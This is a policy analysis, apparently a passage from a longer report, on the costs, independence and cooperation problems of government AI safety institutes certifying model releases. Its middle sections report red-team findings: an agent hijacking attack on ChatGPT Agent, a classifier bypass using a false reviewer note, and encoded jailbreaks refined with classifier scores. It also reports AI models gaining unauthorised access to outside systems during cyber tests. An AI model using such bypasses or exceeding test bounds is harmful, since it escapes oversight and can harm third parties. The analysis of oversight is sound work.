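Twenty certificates would probably not be enough either. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6 in February, its first Mythos model in April, Fable 5 by June and Mythos 5.1 later in the year. Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro within five months. If 11 developers each introduced four models a year, there would be 44 models to certify and $341,000 for each, less than half the lowest labour estimate. This count includes the five developers that have agreements with CAISI, plus Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

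UK AISI's record gives a rough check on these numbers. It tested 30 models between November 2023 and January 2026, about 14 a year, and its present budget is roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 on far less money, so a small team can run many tests if each is narrow, but a certifier has less freedom to choose the scope.

Users of a popular open-weight model may publish hundreds or thousands of modified versions, some compressed to run on cheaper hardware and others fine-tuned for a new purpose. If ten certified models had 500 versions each (again an assumption), testing all 5,000 would leave $3,000 per version. An institute could instead certify only the original and require its safeguards to survive modification, so that one certificate covers every version within the stated limits. That certificate would have to claim tamper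 resistance, which takes the most testing and has the weakest evidence. A certificate without that claim would be cheaper but would cover only the exact file that the institute tested.

### What government testers have that others lack

There is still a good case for the institutes to do at least the most sensitive tests. Few other public bodies have a hundred people who can train a language model, attack it and study its internal workings. The institutes sell no products, and their colleagues in government have information about weapons and cyber operations that private testers cannot access.

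Weapons specialists with this secret knowledge know which steps defeated past programmes, so they can write test questions about those steps instead of questions whose answers are in any good textbook. They can also tell a workable recipe from a useless one, which CAISI did not try to do with GLM-5.2. They can advise on how much help is too much because they know what a would-be attacker already has.

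A private company could hire people with security clearances, but Sexton expects it would find it harder than a government agency would to get classified information. CAISI relies partly on other departments for this advantage. Its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations and work with the departments that hold classified information, and IFP expects it to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. UK AISI has closer ties to the intelligence world. Its website lists Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director.

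If an institute keeps its test questions secret, developers can't easily contest its results and outside scientists can't check them. It would therefore need to pay a second cleared team to repeat some of the tests.

Shared tools can reduce costs. UK AISI gives Inspect away, and the two institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together. IFP notes that a set of tests, once built, can run for years before it needs major updates, so later certificates should cost less than the first. The saving is probably smaller for tamper resistance than for capability tests, because testers can put the same virology questions to every model but need new attacks for a new safeguard. Qi and colleagues found the weaknesses in TAR and RepNoise by studying those defences closely.

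### Whether more money would be enough

There is wide agreement that CAISI needs more money. IFP proposes two possible budgets. A limited center, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. An equipped one, at $84 million a year, could carry out every task assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and foreign standards bodies, and $3.5 million for bringing expertise into government. Most of the rest is for computing, contractors and support staff.

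IFP presents $84 million as modest. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on CAISI as Britain spends on its own institute, CAISI would get $850 million. The Commerce Department could provide some of the money without waiting for Congress, since IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion account for laboratory work is flexible.

IFP's $84 million estimate for an equipped CAISI doesn't include certifying releases. That CAISI would have less for monitoring and running evaluations, before computing and overheads, than the $15 million that the worked example spends on 20 certificates. If it also certified models, it would need a larger budget or have to cut back other work.

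Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced his bill on 25 June. According to FedScoop, he offered an amendment to raise the center's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. The uncertainty is reasonable because Congress hasn't decided whether the center should only test models or also rule on them.

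Pay is harder to fix than the total budget. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal scale in Washington in 2025, and says senior researchers and team leaders would need more. NIST can pay above the cap under special hiring rules, but a leading AI developer can still offer an experienced researcher several times as much. Job security also matters at CAISI, which has had turnover among its directors and whose page of agreements disappeared within a week. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests that making the center permanent in law might help it attract talent.

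Britain has shown that a government can hire technical AI staff. It set up a recruitment team with staff from companies such as X and Google DeepMind, and UK AISI passed 100 technical staff within about three years of the taskforce's launch. At IFP's rates, $84 million would pay for about 185 people. If Congress provided the money for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027, and CAISI then grew from 33 people at the British pace, it would reach 185 in 2031. The United States has a larger pool of candidates and might hire faster, but developers release new models every few months.

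The federal budget process is also slow. The administration prepared its $27 million request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out, and by early December 2026 Congress still hadn't decided on it. A certifier that depended on yearly appropriations would always have a hiring budget based on the models of a year or two earlier. Fees from developers could grow with the number of applications, but they would give the certifier a financial reason to please applicants.

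More money would buy better tests, but testers could still try only the attacks they knew about. Testing one claim thoroughly enough to cover 1,000 outside attempts costs $2.9 million at $50 a run, so testing 20 such claims would cost about $58 million. A center with $100 million could pay for that and still employ some people to plan the attacks.

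## Whether a power to block would cost the institutes developers' cooperation

Some of the most useful information about a model is known only to its developer, so even $100 million would not buy it. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the filters that guard Claude, Anthropic gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the specific requests its policies prohibit. Without that help, the testers would have spent part of their budget rediscovering this information. But Anthropic might have withheld the record of weaknesses if the testers could have used it to stop a launch.

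### The argument and who holds it

Set out in full, the argument against giving an institute a power to block releases goes like this:

1. The institutes learn a great deal from the information and access that developers volunteer.
2. Developers volunteer these things because the institutes can't use them to stop a release.
3. If an institute could block releases, developers would stop volunteering.
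4. The institute could not make up the loss in other ways, such as legal demands.
5. Therefore an institute that certified releases would be worse at finding risks.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth premise, because an institute that lost developers' goodwill but gained a power to demand documents might be better off overall.

In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute comes closest to this view when it warns about trust in UK AISI. SCL reported that the UK government had a voluntary role in mind for a statutory institute, which is consistent with the argument but falls short of an endorsement. In the United States, Senator Ted Budd wrote to White House officials in June 2026 that CAISI's experts had become a trusted resource for developers by working with them. That supports the first premise, but Budd (2026) was asking officials to let CAISI keep publishing its research and didn't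 discuss a power to block.

Some opponents of compulsory vetting don't argue that it would make developers less cooperative. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, objects that start-ups could not afford vetting and that approval would give a false sense of security. He also thinks developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to police themselves, and points out that Anthropic discovered the dangers of its first Mythos model through its own tests. If he is right, most of those reasons would remain even if an institute could block releases.

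### What the institutes found with developers' help

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described the institutes' findings. The AI Security Institute welcomed the two accounts, and CAISI cites them as evidence of concrete security improvements. The companies had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, but their accounts are detailed enough to make clear what kind of help they got.

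OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections, but CAISI combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker tricks the agent into following the wrong instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Although CAISI had used early access to learn how the system worked, the attack and the fix both came after release.

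An article from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, gives a rosier account of UK AISI's work than OpenAI does. It credits the institute with finding more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and says that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. The institute did produce more than a dozen detailed reports, but they came from work on ChatGPT Agent as well as GPT-5. OpenAI sorted the reports by urgency. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how the company enforces its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers, the filters that flag dangerous text. OpenAI doesn't claim to have fixed every weakness, or to have finished the work before either launch. The reports also concerned ways round the safeguards against biological misuse, and someone who gets round a safeguard may still be far from able to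 develop a weapon.

The work seems to have made a difference. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on many forbidden requests, took sophisticated techniques. It also set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and closed the account.

Anthropic similarly reports that government testers got harmful text past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them, and Anthropic says it redesigned the safeguard instead of fixing only that flaw. It says the testers found weaknesses before and after deployment.

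Much of this depended on help the companies had no duty to provide. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts while UK AISI was testing. Anthropic showed testers the scores its classifiers gave each attempt. If a filter only blocks or allows, testers can't tell which failed attacks came closer to working. With scores, a tester who sees that a change lowered the danger score from, say, 0.98 to 0.91 can keep that change and try another. One of the institutes' automated systems improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked almost universally.

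So the first premise is well supported for hosted models. It is weaker for open-weight models, because most of this help went into testing filters and monitors that don't protect downloaded weights, and CAISI learned a good deal about GLM-5.2 after Z.ai simply published it. An open-weight developer could still volunteer valuable help, such as the weights before release, a description of what it filtered out of the training data, and the attacks that worked in its own tests.

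The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee credits voluntary cooperation with making UK AISI's work possible. But it warns that such cooperation doesn't guarantee that developers will disclose incidents, or that anybody will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

### Why developers volunteer

UK AISI's access has gone up and down even though it has never had the power to block a release. After it missed out on access in 2024, a committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developers that had refused, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*.

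Access failed again in September 2026, for a different reason. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that access returned after 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

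An institute's lack of power to block releases is therefore not enough to secure developers' cooperation. It could still be necessary, but the British record can't show whether it is, because the British institute has never had that power.

Developers have other motives for cooperating. They get free help from experts who know things about weapons that the company's own staff may not. They also want outsiders to vouch for them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them report their conclusions. Personal trust also matters, and CEPA credits UK AISI's recruits from leading developers with building it between the institute and the companies.

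Some developers may want a stronger tester. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI to do it, as part of a single national regime. A company that was very reluctant to tell the government about its models would be unlikely to propose this, although support for government testing does not imply support for a power to block releases.

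The second premise also assumes that developers can safely share information with an institute that has no power to block releases. That was more plausible before June 2026, when CAISI's parent department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Whatever CAISI's own powers are, a developer that tells it about a serious weakness now has to consider who else in government might hear of it. Giving CAISI a veto would therefore discourage disclosure less than the argument implies.

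### When it would pay to hide a weakness

A simple model helps to separate the things that matter. Suppose a developer discovers a weakness shortly before release. It gains by disclosing it if

$$V + qF > pD,$$

where $V$ is the value of the institute's help, $q$ is the chance that the authorities find out about a weakness the developer has hidden, $F$ is the penalty for hiding it, $p$ is the chance that disclosure leads to a delay, and $D$ is the cost of that delay.

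The figures that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Say the help is worth $5 million, and disclosure brings a 20% chance of a $100 million delay. The expected cost of the delay is $20 million, so without a penalty the developer is $15 million better off keeping quiet. If there is a 30% chance of being caught, the penalty has to satisfy

$$5 + 0.3F > 20, \qquad F > 50,$$

in millions of dollars. A penalty above $50 million makes disclosure worthwhile.

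If nobody can delay the release, then $p = 0$ and the developer discloses just to get the help. To that extent, the model supports the argument. But without a penalty, the developer stops disclosing once the chance of a delay exceeds $V/D$, which is only 5% here, and informal pressure from a government could easily create a chance that high.

The table gives the smallest penalty that works for other values, still assuming the help is worth $5 million and the delay costs $100 million.

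| Chance of getting caught | 10% chance of delay | 20% chance of delay | 40% chance of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $150 million | $350 million |
| 30% | $17 million | $50 million | $117 million |
| 60% | $8 million | $25 million | $58 million |

Actual penalties vary widely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30% chance of getting caught carries a negligible expected cost of $300,000. The EU's AI Act sets the same maximum fine for misleading the European Commission as for refusing its requests, and a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million for either. A developer that gives its weights away and earns little would face a maximum of €15 million, well below the $50 million in the example, though a delay would probably cost it less too.

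A certifier could instead make disclosure cheaper. If it promised that a weakness reported by the developer would lead only to a short pause for repairs, costing $20 million, the expected cost would fall to $4 million. That is less than the value of the help, so the developer would disclose without any threat. A short pause is realistic for a hosted product, since OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in a day. But if the weakness is virology knowledge in the weights of an open model, a proper repair might mean filtering the data and training again, which could take months. The developer would then be most tempted to keep quiet in the case where a mistake is hardest to undo.

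The model leaves out some possibilities. A developer can hide only the weaknesses it knows about, so it may look for fewer of them if the penalty for hiding them is large. A certifier would therefore have to require certain tests as well as honest reports. Open-weight models are easier to check because outsiders can find weaknesses themselves, but they would still need internal documents or a whistleblower to prove that the developer had known.

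It also treats cooperation as handing over a single fact. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week during the 2025 work, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems in response to what the testers found. A law can require a developer to hand over a document, but it would be hard to draft one that makes engineers share their hunches informally. This kind of help would be the hardest to replace of everything a certifier might lose.

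### How aviation separated reporting from enforcement

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

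The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started its own reporting programme in 1975. People feared that its promise of immunity was not genuine, according to the official chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). According to the programme staff's history in the FAA's *ASRS*, the regulator soon realised that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting the programme, so it asked NASA, which had no such power, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened under NASA on 15 April 1976.

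Pilots, controllers and mechanics who make or see a dangerous mistake can report it to NASA. NASA removes anything that identifies the people involved, has experts analyse the report, and sends out warnings and research. The FAA offers limited immunity from enforcement to those who report within 10 days. The FAA may not ask NASA who they are, and NASA may not tell it. The protection excludes crimes and accidents. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, had to win an internal fight to make the immunity strong enough for people to talk. By 2016 the reporting system had received more than 1.3 million reports, according to its director (Connell, 2016).

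This is good evidence for the third premise, because a regulator with strong reason to want the information concluded that people would not confide in it and moved the job to another agency. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody ran the two systems side by side and the guarantees may have mattered as much as the change of agency. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, asks whether immunity was the vital provision.

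However, the FAA kept its powers to certify and ground aircraft. Aviation has one agency receive confidential information and another make the decisions, so its example counts against giving a veto to the body that receives the information, but not against having a veto.

The reporting system would work badly for AI developers. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report without losing the lesson, because thousands of other pilots might make the same mistake. But there are perhaps a dozen leading AI developers, so a report detailed enough to be useful would often reveal its source. A certifier also needs to know which model has the weakness, because it must decide whether to certify that model. And the programme's staff warn that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample of what goes wrong, so a certifier could not treat the absence of reports as evidence of safety. The system would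 work better for individual employees, who could report shortcuts in testing without giving their names.

Accident investigation may be a more useful comparison. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, partly because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator. The board can demand records and examine wreckage, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It recommends changes, and the FAA decides whether to order them. The board therefore doesn't rely on goodwill for its evidence, yet the people who provide it know that the board won't punish them. An institute could likewise have a legal right to a model's weights and test records without the power to block its release.

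Crashes leave wreckage, though, so nobody disputes that something happened. A certifier has to learn about a weakness before it hurts anyone, when the developer may be the only one who knows about it.

Companies may also mislead a gatekeeper, as happened in aviation. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS, flight-control software that contributed to two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. The staff were deciding how much training pilots would need, and more training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to its airline customers. The legal duty to be honest was clear, but the FAA still did not get the information in time.

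### Information that developers must hand over

Regulators in other industries get most of their evidence by demanding it. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI with medicines, which companies can't sell until they have met regulators' standards and provided clinical trial results. It concludes that testing is only meaningful if someone can refuse approval, and it wants UK AISI and other regulators to have powers to obtain models, training data and documentation. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) similarly complains that the June executive order in the United States created the framework for a workable regime but didn't make it mandatory.

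The comparison with medicines shows a gap in the disclosure model, which is based on the assumption that a developer can keep quiet and still go ahead with its release. Under a licensing law, a company that provides no evidence gets no permission, so it loses the product's whole value. Drug companies talk constantly to regulators who can refuse them, because that is how they get a drug approved.

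That answers much of the fourth premise, but a company will mainly provide what the regulator knows to ask for. Medicines regulators have had decades to decide what a trial should measure. Testing of safeguards in open-weight models is far less developed, and UK AISI's most useful findings came from an exchange in which neither side knew beforehand what to look for. The cooperation argument is therefore strongest while test methods are immature. It should weaken as they settle, because a certifier could then list more of what it needs as required evidence.

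A tester that depends on a developer's goodwill also has a reason not to publish a report that would embarrass the developer. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current practice suits companies better than it suits regulators or the public. If goodwill makes the tester's reports milder, the public would lose less without it than the argument implies. One way to judge whether it does is to look at what a tester publishes when it depends on the developer for everything.

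### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has been in that position several times. It cannot block model releases, and it sees only what companies agree to show it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it would very likely have noticed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably contain most of what remained. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

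METR published its assessment on 20 October. The best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July. But they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

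The last point supports the first premise unusually directly, because Anthropic volunteered information and the reviewers thought worse of its monitoring as a result.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording and improved one of its methods but did not change its conclusions. Even an unused veto could make a reviewer cautious, though this review plainly wasn't gentle, and the public might never hear about a review that a company had suppressed.

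METR had more access and better terms for its next review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) drew on a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

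METR had also pressed Anthropic before October. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a February risk report. The second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards and then gave it more access, so public criticism did not end the cooperation in this case.

All of this is compatible with the cooperation argument. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop it from releasing a model, which may be why Anthropic gives it access. In a post titled *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given. The reviews are better evidence on whether friendly relations keep a tester from publishing unwelcome findings. They suggest that a tester can depend on a developer and still publish such findings,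 although they involve only one tester and one developer, which had publicly promised to accept scrutiny.

### Whether developers became less open after June 2026

The June restrictions were the closest thing so far to a test of the third premise, because they showed developers that the American government would stop a release. Before then, openness among developers was fairly broad. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the February and March pilot study that became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

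Industry representatives were at first wary of pressing the White House for answers, in case it responded with export controls, according to a Politico report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). An adviser who works with leading developers described them as "walking on eggshells". A company that is afraid to ask the government about its policy may well hesitate to tell it about a flaw, although fear of asking questions is not the same as hiding weaknesses.

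Over the following months, however, Anthropic disclosed a great deal, even though the restrictions had hit it hardest. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which staff discovered in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing to share records with outsiders had led Anthropic to the fourth incident, a benefit of cooperation that the usual argument leaves out.

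UK AISI also kept some valuable access and published what it found. On 4 August it reported on tests of Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The report was awkward for both Anthropic and UK AISI, which had set up the test. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. In October, Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report.

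Also in October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results. The August risk report had been candid too. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its admissions, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic appears to have kept talking, which is evidence against the third premise if that premise predicts that developers will stop talking once a government can block them. But the test was weak. The incidents had affected outsiders, whom Anthropic needed to notify, so some of the incidents would probably have become public anyway. Nobody outside a developer can count the weaknesses it kept to itself. The restrictions were also brief, and the companies may have seen them as an emergency that would not recur. Most of the evidence comes from one developer,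 which has a stated policy of openness, so it is of little help in predicting how Moonshot or Z.ai would respond.

UK AISI suffered the clearest loss of cooperation after June, though it had blocked nobody. After the US government showed that it could take a model off the market, an American company would have found it hard to refuse a White House request to keep new models from the British.

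## Independence from governments and from developers

The White House has also intervened in the running of CAISI. A certifier with good staff and full access to models could still give wrong answers if politicians or developers can influence its decisions.

A certifier is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in its decisions can change them. An interested party could influence a decision by replacing the person who makes it, blocking publication or cutting the certifier's funding. A government could also give the certifier, or its parent department, a second job that an honest decision would make harder. The table assesses both institutes on these points.

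| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head | The Commerce Department, with White House intervention in 2026 | The government, with no statute protecting the post |
| Who controls publication | The administration, which reportedly halted assessments in June 2026 | The institute in practice, but ministers could overrule it |
| Who pays | Congress, mostly year by year | The taxpayer, though developers help to fund some outside research |
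| The parent department's other aims | Economic growth and American leadership in AI | Investment in AI and its wider use |

Neither institute charges developers for tests, which gives both an advantage over private auditors that live on clients' fees.

### CAISI's changes of leadership

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was out after four days, according to a letter Ro Khanna sent the Commerce Secretary in August. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still going through onboarding, so it's unclear whether he ever formally held the job. The department said it had decided to go in a different direction and gave the post to Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

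MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War had declared the company a supply chain risk.

It is reasonable to argue that a developer's recent employee should not direct CAISI, since the director oversees tests of that developer's models. But the department did not make that argument publicly, and CAISI had not applied such a rule to everyone. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led model alignment at OpenAI, as Transformer notes. If the Post's account is right, the White House objected to one particular company, with which it was in dispute. The next director would have had good reason to worry about issuing that company a favourable certificate.

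Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, which said that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the new executive order into effect. The officials, who included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, were increasingly concerned that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

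The security concern is serious, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help somebody repeat the attack. Senator Budd accepted that leading models can create significant vulnerabilities, but he wanted CAISI to keep publishing. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that businesses use CAISI's reports to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*. Khanna's letter cites press reports that the White House forced out both Fall and Burns, but most accounts describe Fall's exit simply as a resignation.

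Transformer reports that under Fall, CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the June withdrawal, but that its results had little influence. Cabinet members, White House advisers and business leaders fought over the decision instead. Besides having political control over CAISI, officials could ignore its findings.

In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said that about six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center. The White House may therefore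 have helped run CAISI well before the publication order.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that, according to two former officials, the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the White House could have findings altered or muted to please the industry. Supporters think the center could gain prominence and perhaps money.

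Both sides could be right, because being close to power helps an adviser but is riskier for a certifier. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more influence across its government than CAISI has, and UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The risk for a certifier is that White House officials, who negotiate with developers over exports, military contracts and much else, would be tempted to use a certificate as a bargaining chip.

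At the time of the November story, CAISI had no permanent leader. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was its acting director. The Commerce Department had named him in its statement to The Daily Signal for *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026).

### What CAISI stopped publishing

The halt was not complete. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, a month after the Journal's report. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, on 23 July, and NIST updated it on 12 August.

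The GLM-5.2 report also includes CAISI's comparison results for named American models. On ExploitBench, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%. CAISI could evidently still release some facts about American models' cyber ability despite the order. But the public no longer gets reports devoted to an American model, like those that the American institute and UK AISI jointly published in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

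Some findings on Chinese models are also no longer published. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether these models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP cite reporting that CAISI has stopped publishing such material, and the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on it. The security argument for withholding it is weak, since a report on a chatbot's propaganda would do little to help anyone build a weapon.

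CAISI still publishes guidance. Besides the uplift draft, NIST has announced practices for preparing for incidents during model training and testing. The Associated Press's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. Most likely, the order covered model assessments and officials allowed exceptions for Chinese models.

Those exceptions would be awkward for a certifier, even if each had a sound security reason. The public would read about foreign models' failings in detail but see little about American models beyond their scores on a chart. A certifier that needed permission to publish might also be unable to announce that it had withdrawn a certificate.

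### A testing framework that outsiders can't read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework required by the June executive order. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the testing metrics were also secret. Some large companies got a preview, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework.

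Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices on 1 September. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also wants to know which companies are taking part and what legal authority the framework rests on.

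The government released 132 pages within about two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. By early November, the administration had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

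Allen argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The public evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the framework is formally voluntary and outsiders don't know what happens to a model that does badly. Allen also describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers don't release their code. If that's right, the framework may not cover open-weight models at all, which would fit with the government's decision to preview it mainly to large companies.

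Suppose the government did issue certificates under an unpublished requirement. Their value to an outsider would depend on how strict the requirement was. Say that a quarter of new models are dangerous, and that a strict requirement passes 5% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones. The chance that a certified model is dangerous is then

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.05}{0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.90} \approx 1.8\%.$$

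Suppose instead that the requirement is lax and passes 90% of the dangerous models and 95% of the safe ones. The same calculation gives a 24% chance that a certified model is dangerous, so the certificate provides almost no information. Somebody who can't read the requirement, and thinks the strict and lax versions are equally likely, should put the chance at about 15%. A strict certifier would lose most of the value of its work by keeping the requirement secret.

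Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. An agency could hold one developer to the strict version of a requirement and a friendlier developer to the lax version, and the two certificates would look identical. Even an honest agency would give an advantage to any company it had briefed, because that company could test its model against the requirement before applying.

Institutes have good reasons to keep test questions secret. Questions about weapons can teach people about weapons, and public questions end up in training data. For instance, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well behind the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and has not published. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that test, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

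The case for hiding the pass mark is weaker but has some merit. A foreign government might infer from a published limit on cyber ability what American networks can withstand. A developer who knows the limit might also train a model to score just below it without making the model less dangerous.

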